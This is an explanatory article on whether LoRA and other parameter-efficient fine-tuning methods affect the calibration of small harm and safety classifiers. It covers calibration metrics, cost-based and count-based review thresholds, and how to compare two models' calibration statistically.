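# Does parameter-efficient fine-tuning distort the calibration of small classifiers?

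## Small classifiers, fine-tuning and calibration

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one of a fixed set of labels, such as harmful or safe, or right or wrong. Developers often build one by taking a small language model trained on a large body of general text and training it further on labelled examples. Small models here are either encoders, which turn text into numbers and have roughly 60 to 450 million weights, or generative models, which write text and have up to about 8 billion. The classifier usually gives a score between 0 and 1 along with its label.

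Suppose a messaging company uses a small model to score each message for harm, and sends every message that scores above 0.8 to a human reviewer. The guide to OpenAI's *Moderation* service similarly suggests that developers can use its category scores in routing rules and human-review queues. If the company's scores are probabilities, about eight in ten of the messages that score 0.8 are harmful, and the company can work out how much harmless material its reviewers will read. But the scores may not be probabilities. A forum post, *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, appears to quote OpenAI's documentation as warning that its scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities".

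Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Many developers now train classifiers with LoRA, which saves computing resources by training only a small set of added weights. The question is whether classifiers trained this way are less well calibrated than those whose weights are all trained.

### From language model to classifier

A language model is a stack of layers, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by large matrices of weights. For each token (a word or word piece) in the input, the top layer outputs a list of numbers called the hidden state. The list has 768 numbers in RoBERTa-base, an encoder common in research on this question. *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues, 2019) followed what was already standard practice to turn BERT, a similar encoder, into a classifier. The input begins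 with a special classification token, and a new linear layer, often called the classification head, converts the hidden state at that token into one logit per label. A logit is a raw score that can be any real number.

A generative model doesn't need the new layer, because it already computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary when it predicts the next word. A developer can put the message in a prompt that ends with "VERDICT:" and compare the logits of "safe" and "unsafe". In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained prompt-safety classifiers with about 400 million weights using each method. They point out that training with a new head only has to make the two classes separable in the hidden state, while training with label words has to shift probability onto the verdict words out of a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens, some of which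 are equally good answers.

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

p(label i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a message gets a logit of 2.0 for "harmful" and 0.6 for "safe". The softmax exponentiates these to 7.39 and 1.82, then divides each by their sum, so "harmful" scores 7.39 / 9.21, or 0.80. With two labels, the score depends only on the difference between the logits, so any pair 1.4 apart gives the same result. Doubling both logits increases the difference to 2.8 and the score to 0.94. The label is still "harmful", and doubling the logits for every message would keep the messages in the same order. The softmax doesn't ensure that either score matches the share of such messages that are in fact harmful. Training sets the size of the logits, so the training method could affect calibration.

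### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning means training a pre-trained model further on labelled examples. In full fine-tuning, every weight may change. The drawback is that each new task produces another complete set of weights to store and deploy (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021, *LoRA*). Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) freezes the pre-trained weights and trains a small set of added ones.

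LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the commonest PEFT method. Take a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns. Full fine-tuning may replace it with any other matrix of the same size. LoRA keeps W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, and α is a constant the developer chooses to scale the change. A maps an input of k numbers to r numbers, and B maps those to d numbers, so the change can respond to at most r independent directions in the input. B starts at zero, so training starts from the pre-trained matrix. After training, the developer can add the change to W. The classifier then has the same shape and speed as one from full fine-tuning, so any difference in their scores must come from the values of the weights.

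LoRA trains far fewer weights than full fine-tuning. *HypeLoRA* (Trojan and Gebala, 2026), a study of calibration in RoBERTa, uses 768 × 768 matrices and a rank of 8. Full fine-tuning trains 768 × 768 = 589,824 weights in each such matrix. LoRA trains two factors, one 768 × 8 and the other 8 × 768, with 12,288 weights in total, or about 2% as many. Applying LoRA to two matrices in each of RoBERTa-base's 12 layers gives 294,912 trained weights. This agrees with the 0.3 million that Hu and colleagues list for LoRA on that model, compared with 125 million for full fine-tuning.

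A new classification head starts from random values and trains in full under both LoRA and full fine-tuning. LoRA therefore limits how far the hidden state can change, but not how large the head can make the logits. In their LoRA classifiers that used label words, Alderete and colleagues also froze the output layer, so the verdict could change only through the hidden state.

Other PEFT methods add their weights elsewhere. Adapters, which Houlsby and colleagues introduced for PEFT, are small bottleneck layers inserted between the frozen ones. Prefix tuning (Li and Liang, 2021, *Prefix-Tuning*) puts trained vectors in front of the input, and the model processes them as if they were extra tokens. (IA)³, which Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, trains vectors that scale some of the model's internal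 signals.

### Calibration and how to measure it

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual formal definition. Write Ŷ for the label that the model predicts, Y for the true label and P̂ for the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to the label it predicts. The model is perfectly calibrated if

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1.

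If a model is calibrated, 80 out of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 are expected to be correct. A model is overconfident where its confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident where its confidence is lower. With two labels, confidence never drops below 0.5. For example, a message with a harm score of 0.1 counts as a prediction of "safe" with confidence 0.9. One can also apply the definition directly to the harm score and ask what share of the messages scored 0.8 are harmful. This is closer to what the company with the review queue wants to know.

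No finite test set can settle whether the equation holds, because hardly any two messages share exactly the same score. The usual way round this is to sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of those gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

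where nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m and N is the total. Here is an invented example with 1,000 messages.

| Confidence range | Predictions | Correct | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 100 | 54 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 100 | 60 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 200 | 136 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.014 |
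| 0.8–0.9 | 200 | 152 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.018 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 400 | 352 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.032 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.070, so confidence differs from accuracy by seven percentage points on average. The model is overconfident in every bin. ECE alone doesn't show this because it drops the sign of each gap, but a reliability diagram does. The diagram plots the accuracy in each bin against the confidence, and a perfectly calibrated model lies on the diagonal. All five points here would fall below it. The diagram doesn't show how many predictions are behind each point, so the lowest bin, with 100 messages, looks as important as the highest, with 400. Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on the choice of bin boundaries.

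Two other common measures need no bins. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) takes the probability that the model gave to the true label of each item and adds up the negative logarithms, or averages them. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between probability and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the harm score and yᵢ is 1 for a harmful message and 0 for a safe one. A harmful message that scores 0.8 adds 0.22 to the NLL total and 0.04 to the sum of squares. A safe message that scores 0.99 adds 4.61 and 0.98. NLL can grow without limit as a wrong prediction approaches certainty, whereas no single item can add more than 1 to the sum of squares. In expectation, both measures reach their minimum only when the probabilities match the true frequencies. Statisticians call such a measure a proper scoring rule.

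Fine-tuning ordinarily minimises NLL, also called cross-entropy loss, on the training examples, but this does not ensure good calibration on new messages. Guo and colleagues explain that once a network labels nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce the loss by raising its confidence. Its accuracy on new messages may not rise to match.

### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

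A calibrated model can still be a poor one. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that always states a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help find the errors. The messaging company could face an extreme version of this if 5% of its messages were harmful and the model scored every message 0.05. The score would equal the base rate, the overall share of harmful messages, so the ECE would be zero, yet the reviewer would never receive any messages.

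A model that scores every harmful message 0.45 and every safe one 0.40 ranks them perfectly. Its ROC-AUC, the standard measure of ranking, is 1, the highest possible value. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly drawn harmful message scores higher than a randomly drawn safe one. But the model's scores are wrong as probabilities, because all of the messages at 0.45 are harmful and none of those at 0.40 are. A threshold of 0.8 again leaves the review queue empty. Lowering it to 0.42 would separate harmful messages from safe ones perfectly, whereas no threshold can separate them if a model gives every message 0.05.

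The Brier score reflects both calibration and ranking, but it is not always a good guide to usefulness. The constant model gets a better (lower) score than the perfect ranker, about 0.05 compared with about 0.17.

So a finding that LoRA and full fine-tuning are equally accurate, or rank equally well, doesn't show whether they are equally well calibrated. In the earlier example, where the classifier's logits all double, accuracy at a cut-off of 0.5 and ROC-AUC stay the same, but every message that used to score above 0.67 now scores above 0.8 and goes to the reviewer.

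### Two opposed expectations

There are reasons to expect LoRA either to protect calibration or to damage it. The case for protection comes from He, Chen and Zhu (2023), in *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*. They found that before fine-tuning, RoBERTa-base is fairly well calibrated at filling in hidden words, its original task, even on text from other domains. Full fine-tuning distorts the features (patterns the model extracts from text) behind this calibration. They hypothesised that methods which preserve those features would give better-calibrated classifiers. LoRA is an obvious method to try because it freezes the pre-trained weights.

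Work on forgetting lends this some support. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, found that LoRA preserves more of a model's performance outside the training domain than full fine-tuning does. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports the same even where both methods fit the task equally well, though not at large learning rates (the learning rate sets the size of each training step). *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) still records a substantial loss under plain LoRA, so the protection is only partial. The argument is also incomplete, because a new classification head starts from random weights and has no earlier calibration to preserve, and because good probabilities for hidden words may not carry over to "harmful" and "safe".

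LoRA may, on the other hand, learn less than full fine-tuning. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models*, describe it as having a reduced capacity to fit the data. In *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, Steele (2026) compared the two methods on sentence pairs that had each been labelled by 100 people. On the pairs the labellers disagreed about most, the loss rose during LoRA training but fell during full fine-tuning. Steele attributes this to LoRA's limited rank, but the learning rate may also have contributed. Steele used the same rate for both methods, whereas Alderete and colleagues by default set LoRA's ten times higher than full fine-tuning's.

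A model can fit the data poorly and still be well calibrated. A model that cannot distinguish two kinds of message may still give them a confidence of 0.6 and be right six times in ten. The rank limit distorts the scores only if it creates a gap between confidence and accuracy, and lower accuracy alone does not imply such a gap.

Both expectations could be true of the same classifier, because they concern partly different messages. Preserved features should help most with text unlike the training data, and a limited fit should hurt most on borderline cases, where human labellers disagree.

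## Deciding whether a threshold needs calibrated scores

Whether poor calibration does harm depends on how the scores are used. The messaging company compares each score with a threshold. If it chose that threshold by reasoning about probabilities, badly calibrated scores will put the wrong messages in the review queue. They may do no harm if the company instead chose the threshold by counting how many messages score above it.

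### Thresholds worked out from costs

Suppose a false alarm (flagging a harmless message) costs C_FP, a miss (passing a harmful one) costs C_FN, and correct decisions cost nothing. If a message is harmful with probability p, flagging it costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average and passing it costs p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when p × C_FN is larger than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

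Elkan (2001) derived this threshold in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and pointed out that acting on the less likely possibility can be the best choice. For example, a bank may rationally refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

The right threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) gives an example in which a false alarm costs four times as much as a miss, so the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. The costs therefore justify the messaging company's threshold of 0.8 only if a wasted review is four times as bad as a harmful message reaching its reader. A safety team is more likely to consider the harmful message worse. If a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 0.048.

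Both costs need the same baseline. A review takes the reviewer's time whether or not the message is harmful. If a review costs 1 and a missed harmful message costs 21, a miss costs 20 more than catching the message, so the formula should use 20. Elkan found inconsistent baselines in the cost table of a public dataset on German credit.

Now suppose the model's logits are twice as large as they should be. With two labels, the difference between the logits is the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), so doubling the logits squares the odds. A score at the threshold of 1/21 means odds of 1 to 20, but the true odds are the square root of 1/20, or 0.224, which is a risk of about 18%. The company therefore wrongly passes every message with a true risk between 4.8% and 18%. If 1,000 messages each have a 10% risk, the model scores them at about 0.012, so they all pass, and the 100 harmful ones cost 2,000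 units. Flagging all 1,000 would have cost 900.

The damage depends on where the cut is.

| Cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm | Threshold | True risk at the cut if logits are twice too large | True risk at the cut if logits are half the right size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.091 | 0.0001 |
| 20 | 0.048 | 0.18 | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.94 |

An overconfident model flags too few cases when the threshold is low and too many when it is high. An underconfident model does the reverse, so with a low threshold it can flag more cases than reviewers can handle. At a threshold of 0.5 neither error has any effect, which is one reason accuracy is a poor guide here. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, show that accuracy measures expected cost assuming both kinds of error cost the same. They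 also used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most common metric for binary classifiers at two of them.

### Thresholds set by counting

Instead of estimating how much harm a miss does, a team may decide that it can tolerate flagging 1% of harmless messages, or that its reviewers can read 500 messages a day. To keep false alarms to 1%, it scores a held-out sample of harmless messages and sets the threshold at the score that only 1% of them exceed. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) sets thresholds this way for detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. To match its reviewers' capacity, the team sorts a typical day's messages by score and sets the threshold just below the 500th-highest score.

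These thresholds need only the ranking. Let g be any strictly increasing function, and replace every score s with g(s). Because g keeps the order, the same 1% of harmless messages are still at the top of the sample, and the procedure moves the cut from τ to g(τ). A new message exceeds the new cut exactly when it exceeded the old one:

g(s) > g(τ) if and only if s > τ

If the cut is 0.30, for example, doubling all the logits moves it to about 0.155, and the reviewers receive the same messages. A team that works like this can ignore any difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning that only scales the logits up or down.

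Two separately trained models will usually rank some messages differently, so their queues will differ too. Extreme overconfidence can also create ties in a ranking when scores are rounded. Logit differences of 6 and 7 give scores of 0.9975 and 0.9991, but a system that stores two decimal places records both as 1.00, so no threshold can separate them.

A team that does know its costs can also use counting, provided its sample includes labelled harmful messages. It tries different thresholds on the sample and keeps the one with the lowest total cost. Elkan recommended this for naive Bayes, an older kind of classifier whose scores tend to be too close to 0 or 1 but in roughly the right order. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) similarly recommends plugging the costs into the formula if the classifier is calibrated, and otherwise tuning the threshold or calibrating the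 scores. The search in effect calibrates one point on the scale, because it estimates the score at which the true risk is 4.8%. The team has to repeat it whenever the costs change, whereas with calibrated scores it can just recalculate the threshold.

The way a threshold is set can change which of two models is better. *Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2011) compared a naive Bayes model with a decision tree. Naive Bayes ranked items better, with a ROC-AUC of 0.79 against 0.67, but had the worse Brier score, 0.33 against 0.24. When the threshold came directly from the cost formula, the average loss over a uniform range of cost ratios was 0.328 for naive Bayes and 0.231 for the tree. When the method used only the order of the scores, passing a share of items equal to the formula's threshold and flagging the rest, the average loss was 0.188 for naive Bayes and 0.248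 for the tree. A comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning could reverse in the same way.

### Thresholds copied from elsewhere

Many teams take their threshold from the previous model, a vendor's default or a written policy instead of calculating or fitting one. For example, Talk, a comment platform from Coral, came with a default toxicity threshold of 0.8 for scores from Google's Perspective API. If a comment scored above the threshold, Talk warned the commenter and gave them a chance to revise it. If the revision still scored too high, Talk sent it to a moderator.

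A threshold copied from an old model to a new one works only if their scores share a scale. Two uncalibrated models would share one if their scores were distorted in the same way, but a team can hardly count on that, so in practice calibrated probability is the common scale to aim for. A policy of reviewing anything with more than a 5% chance of being harmful already depends on the scores being calibrated probabilities.

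OpenAI warns developers that it plans to keep upgrading its moderation model, and that custom policies based on its category scores may need recalibration. In *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, Kivlichan announced scores that represent the probability of a violation more accurately and will be "significantly more consistent across future moderation models". That should make it safer to copy a threshold from one model to the next, but it won't keep the number of messages above the threshold constant. A weak but calibrated model may never score anything above 0.8, while a sharper calibrated model may score hundreds of messages above it.

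### Other decisions that need probabilities

Some systems pass low-scoring messages, block high-scoring ones and send the rest to a person. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) gives the general rule of choosing the action with the lowest expected cost, where abstaining can be one of the actions. Suppose that a review costs 1, letting a harmful message through costs 21, blocking a harmless one costs 5, and the reviewer is always right. If p is the probability that a message is harmful, passing it costs 21p on average, reviewing it costs 1, and blocking it costs 5(1 − p). The system should therefore pass messages with p below 1/21, block those with p above 0.8 and send the rest for review.

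If the logits are twice as large as they should be, the review band covers only true risks from 18% to 67%, and the system passes or blocks borderline messages at both ends without human review. In *Concept-Level Risk and Calibration for Governance in Diffusion Foundation Models*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that recalibrating the scores used to oversee image generators can change the action for samples near a policy threshold, but they do not claim that the new actions were more often right.

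The same arithmetic applies to handing uncertain cases to a person or a larger model. If the small model decides alone and picks the better option, the expected cost is the smaller of p × C_FN and (1 − p) × C_FP. Handing the case over is worthwhile when it reduces that cost by more than the cost of the extra work. Overconfidence makes the expected cost of deciding alone look too low, so the model hands over too few cases. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe a similar problem in chains of AI agents, where confidence determines whether the system acts, asks the user or stops, and one component's overconfident mistakes carry over into later steps. A team that always hands over its 200 least certain messages needs only a correct ranking by confidence.

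Combining classifiers can require calibrated scores even when review capacity is fixed. Suppose one model scores harassment and another scores threats, and the company merges their results into a single queue, highest score first. A message with a 30% risk of harassment scores about 0.155 if the harassment model's logits are twice too large. A message with a 20% risk of being a threat scores 0.20 if the threat model is calibrated, so it is wrongly placed ahead of the harassment message even though each model ranks its own messages correctly.

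A company may also want to estimate how many harmful messages it lets through. If the scores are calibrated, it can add up the scores of the messages it passed. This extends a result from Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, who show that the average score of a perfectly calibrated model equals the base rate. Suppose the company passes 10,000 messages, each with a true risk of 4%, so about 400 are harmful. If the logits are twice as large as they should be, each message scores about 0.0017 and the estimate is about 17. The calibration of the lowest scores matters most for this estimate, even though nobody would set a threshold there.

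### Calibration at the cut

ECE averages the gap between predicted and observed frequencies over all scores, but a decision with one threshold depends only on which side of the threshold each message's score falls. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, give an example where a large ECE does not lead to worse decisions. Half of the forecasts give a 40% chance of rain and half give 60%, but it rains on 20% and 80% of those days, respectively, so the ECE is 0.2. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 50% would make the same choices with corrected forecasts.

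The reverse case is more worrying for a safety classifier. Suppose 950 of 1,000 messages score 0.01, and 1% of them are harmful. The other 50 score 0.04, but 15% of them are harmful. The ECE is 0.05 × 0.11 = 0.0055, which would look excellent. With a cut of 0.048, the company passes all 50. The 7.5 harmful messages expected among them cost 150 units, whereas flagging all 50 would have cost 42.5. Over all 1,000 messages, the expected cost is 340 units when it could have been 232.5. When harm is rare, most messages are easy to classify, and an average over all of them can hide a serious error in the few that score close to the cut.

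*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) shows that the loss per item from trusting the scores at a single threshold, compared with the best possible use of the same scores, is at most the ECE. This assumes that the costs C_FP and C_FN add up to 1. Otherwise the limit is the ECE multiplied by their sum, so an ECE of half a percentage point is reassuring only if C_FN is low. In the example the costs add up to 21, so the limit is 21 × 0.0055, or about 0.116 units per message, and the actual loss is 0.1075.

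A provider that sells scores to many customers doesn't know how much each kind of error matters to them. Hu and Wu propose the Calibration Decision Loss for this situation. For each decision, they compare the payoff from trusting the scores with the payoff after replacing each score with the true frequency of the outcome among cases given that score. The loss is the largest difference across all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. It is at most twice the ECE and can be as small as the ECE squared.

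Unfortunately, nobody can estimate this worst case reliably from a finite sample. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, explain why. If every score in the sample is different, each one comes with a single outcome, and in hindsight someone could match every score to its outcome. Even a perfectly calibrated model then seems to cause a large loss. Their own measure gets round this by assuming that users act on roughly rounded scores. Rossellini and colleagues take a different route with Cutoff Calibration Error:

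Cutoff error = the largest value, over all score intervals I, of |average of (yᵢ − pᵢ) × 1[pᵢ in I]|

The bracket is 1 for items whose score falls in the interval and 0 for the rest. The cutoff error can be estimated well, and it limits how much any order-preserving correction of the scores could save. But it can also miss large gaps in small groups, because the gap within an interval can be as large as the cutoff error divided by the share of items there. In the example above, the cutoff error is also 0.0055, which allows a gap of 0.0055 / 0.05 = 0.11 among the 50 messages.

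A team that knows its threshold can ask whether the model is calibrated there, rather than across all scores. In *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021) use net benefit, which counts the true cases a model catches and subtracts its false alarms, weighted by their relative harm. If risk rises with the score, as they assume, a model has the highest net benefit of all its order-preserving recalibrations if and only if it is calibrated at the threshold. Their example is an American guideline that recommends statins to people whose ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease is above 7.5%. There is evidence that the accompanying calculator substantially overestimates this risk, so following it would mean treating too many people.

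*Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) offers two quick minimum checks for a cut t. The share of harmful items among those flagged should be above t, or the team would do better to flag nothing. The share among those passed should be below t, or it would do better to flag everything. In the example with 1,000 messages, 1.7% of the passed messages are harmful, well below the cut of 4.8%, so the classifier meets the second check despite its serious mistake. Because these checks are only a minimum, a team should also label a sample of messages that scored just below the cut.

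If the costs of errors are uncertain but can be narrowed to a range, Flores and colleagues suggest a restricted Brier score. The ordinary Brier score equals the expected cost averaged over every threshold from 0 to 1, including many that no safety team would use. Their version averages only over a plausible range, such as 0.02 to 0.10, where a miss is 49 to 9 times as bad as a false alarm.

### The argument for ranking alone

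Many security researchers would skip most of this analysis and judge a detector by the share of attacks it catches at a low false-alarm rate. This is reasonable because nearly all traffic is harmless, so even a modest false-alarm rate can produce more alerts than reviewers can handle, and nobody can say with much confidence how much harm a missed attack does. Tehabsim and colleagues found jailbreak detectors that had a high ROC-AUC but caught very little of some attack types at false-alarm rates of 1% and 5%. ROC-AUC averages over false-alarm rates that no team would accept, and a good ECE would not have revealed the problem either.

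Miscalibration is also easier to fix than poor ranking. Hoessly notes that a team can often correct it without building a new model, while better ranking usually takes better inputs or a new model. By that argument, someone choosing between LoRA and full fine-tuning should compare how much harm each catches at the intended budget, and fix the calibration later if anything depends on it.

This is sound advice for a single classifier with one threshold and a fixed budget or number of reviews, as long as the team sets the threshold on data that resembles its live traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues found that budgets set on curated prompts often failed on real users' prompts. Flores and colleagues similarly say that ranking metrics suit decisions in which items compete for a limited number of places, while proper scoring rules suit decisions made item by item under uncertain costs, which they consider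 the more common situation.

Even with a fixed budget, ranking messages doesn't show whether the budget is the right size. The ranking could be the same whether the last message in the queue has a 2% or a 40% chance of being harmful. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, a message with a 2% chance isn't worth the reviewers' time, but at 40% the company should probably hire more reviewers.

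## Measuring calibration well enough to compare two models

Suppose the messaging company has trained two classifiers on the same labelled messages, one with LoRA and one with full fine-tuning, and wants to know which gives better probabilities. It will probably have to measure this itself. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Calibration is easy to calculate, but the difference between two models is often smaller than the measurement error.

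### The procedure

The company should first divide its labelled data into four parts with no messages in common: one for training, one for choosing settings such as the learning rate, one for fitting any correction to the scores, and one for the final test. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) similarly divided 50,000 held-out images into 20,000 to fit a correction, 5,000 to choose the bins and 25,000 to measure the error. Published splits also need checking. Alderete and colleagues found that 219 of the 1,964 test rows in their safety dataset repeated a training prompt, 34 of them with a different label. They also estimated that choosing the best learning rate on the test data could by itself produce a gain of about one percentage point.

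The next step is to compute accuracy, mean confidence, NLL, the Brier score and ECE for each model on the test part. *Classifier Calibration* explains that Brier's original definition adds up the squared errors for all labels and runs from 0 to 2, but that many people now halve it. With two labels, a score of 0.20 on the original scale equals 0.10 on the halved one. Trojan and Gebala use the original scale.

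NLL or the Brier score is essential because a model with useless confidences can still do well on ECE and accuracy. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, replaced all the confidences of an 85% accurate image classifier with one number, its average accuracy on held-out data. The predicted labels stayed the same and ECE fell from 0.094 to 0.002. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides all logits by one fitted number, reduced ECE only to 0.026. But the constant confidence more than doubled the NLL, from 0.65 to 1.45.

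Each point in a reliability diagram should sit at the mean score of its bin, because plotting it at the bin's centre can move it by up to half a bin's width and make a calibrated model look miscalibrated.

The company should then repeat the training with several seeds, which fix random choices such as the order of the examples, to see how much the results depend on luck in training. It should also compute bootstrap intervals to see how much the results depend on which messages are in the test set. To bootstrap, it draws a new test set of the same size from the old one, with replacement, and recomputes every measure. Kumar and colleagues did this 1,000 times and reported 90% intervals. When comparing two models, the company should score both on the same resampled messages and record the difference each time, so that luck affecting both models cancels out.

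### How ECE misleads

Suppose a bin contains 100 messages with confidence 0.9, and the model really is right 90% of the time on such messages. The accuracy in the bin still varies by chance, with a standard error of

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03

so anything from 84% to 96% would be unremarkable. The average size of the gap is about 0.8 standard errors, or 2.4 points. ECE takes absolute values, so chance gaps in different bins can't cancel. A perfectly calibrated model with ten such bins would get an ECE of about 0.024.

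*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) confirmed this upward bias by simulation and found that it is worst for the best-calibrated models. The bias also depends on the model's confidence scores. With 100 messages per bin, a perfectly calibrated model would get an ECE of about 0.007 if its confidence were always close to 0.99, but about 0.037 if it were close to 0.7. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) therefore warns against ranking two models by their raw ECE values alone.

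The company can allow for the bias by simulating it. It keeps the model's confidences but replaces the real outcomes with random ones, so that a prediction with confidence 0.9 counts as correct with probability 0.9. Repeating this many times gives the range of ECEs that a perfectly calibrated model with those confidences would get. An actual ECE inside that range is not evidence of miscalibration. The company can instead use a debiased estimator, which subtracts the error expected from chance. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) recommends this for formal tests, because tests that use the plain estimator reject well-calibrated models too often. The debiased estimate can be slightly negative.

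An ordinary bootstrap doesn't remove the bias, and resampling adds noise that tends to push ECE up further. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) offers an alternative confidence interval for a version of ECE that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy. NLL and the Brier score are plain averages over messages, so they don't have this bias.

The choice of bins also matters. Most papers use bins of equal width, but fine-tuned classifiers tend to give very high confidences, so most predictions fall in the top bin. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, examined an image classifier for which nearly 92% of predictions had a confidence above 0.9, leaving only about 8% in the other nine bins. Roelofs and colleagues found that bins with equal numbers of items consistently gave less bias.

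There is no correct number of bins. With too few, overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin cancel out. Kumar and colleagues measured a calibration error of about 0.02 for one corrected image classifier when they used 15 bins, and at least twice that when they used finer bins. But adding bins leaves fewer items in each, which makes the estimate noisier. The sensible course is to use the same bins for both models, try several numbers of bins, and distrust any ranking that changes with the number.

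In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, detecting a miscalibration of two points took a test set of over 10,000 items, and with fewer than 500, only errors above ten points were reliably detectable. They spread the scores evenly between 0 and 1, which makes outcomes noisier than they would be for an accurate classifier, so the company may need somewhat fewer items. But a few hundred messages are still unlikely to be enough to distinguish two models whose ECEs differ by one or two points.

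Because ECE drops the sign of each gap, two very different models can also have the same ECE. If both are 90% accurate, and one always has a confidence of 0.95 and the other 0.85, both have an ECE of 0.05. A system that accepts any label with confidence above 0.9 would accept everything from the first model and nothing from the second. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) keeps the sign. The simplest way to do the same in a results table is to report mean confidence minus accuracy next to ECE.

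### Confidence in the label and the probability of harm

Most papers compute ECE from the model's confidence in its predicted label, but the company's threshold uses the probability of harm. When harm is rare, the confidence can look perfectly calibrated even though high harm scores are badly miscalibrated. The following example uses an invented test set of 10,000 messages, of which 5.7% are harmful.

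| Harm score | Messages | Predicted label | Confidence | Correct | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9,500 | safe | 0.95 | 9,215 | 3% |
| 0.95 | 500 | harmful | 0.95 | 285 | 57% |

Every prediction has confidence 0.95 and 9,500 of the 10,000 are correct, so the ECE is zero. But 43% of the messages that score 0.95 for harm are harmless. Slight underconfidence on the many "safe" predictions cancels severe overconfidence on the few "harmful" ones.

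Class-wise calibration avoids this by requiring the probability of each label to match its frequency. With two labels, checking the harm score is enough, because *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) proves that calibration for one label implies calibration for the other. A calibrated harm score also guarantees calibrated confidence, but the table shows that the reverse is false. *Classifier Calibration* and Vaicenavicius et al. are therefore wrong to call the definitions equivalent for two labels.

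Even the ECE of the harm score is only 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.38 = 0.038 in this example, so the company should also separately report the gap for messages predicted harmful, which is 38 points. Gupta and Ramdas argue for conditioning on the predicted label in this way because whoever receives a confidence also knows which label it belongs to. In the image classifier mentioned above, overall accuracy roughly matched confidence for predictions with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, but accuracy was about 20% for one predicted class and 90% for another.

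Some evidence suggests that rarity itself makes this worse. In an experiment in *Calibrate* (2022), predictions for the common label stayed well calibrated as class imbalance increased, while predictions for the rare label shifted towards overconfidence. Resampling the training data to balance the classes appeared to make calibration worse still. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) also finds that imbalance worsens calibration, in a theoretical analysis of max-margin classifiers, which place the boundary between classes as far as possible from the training examples.

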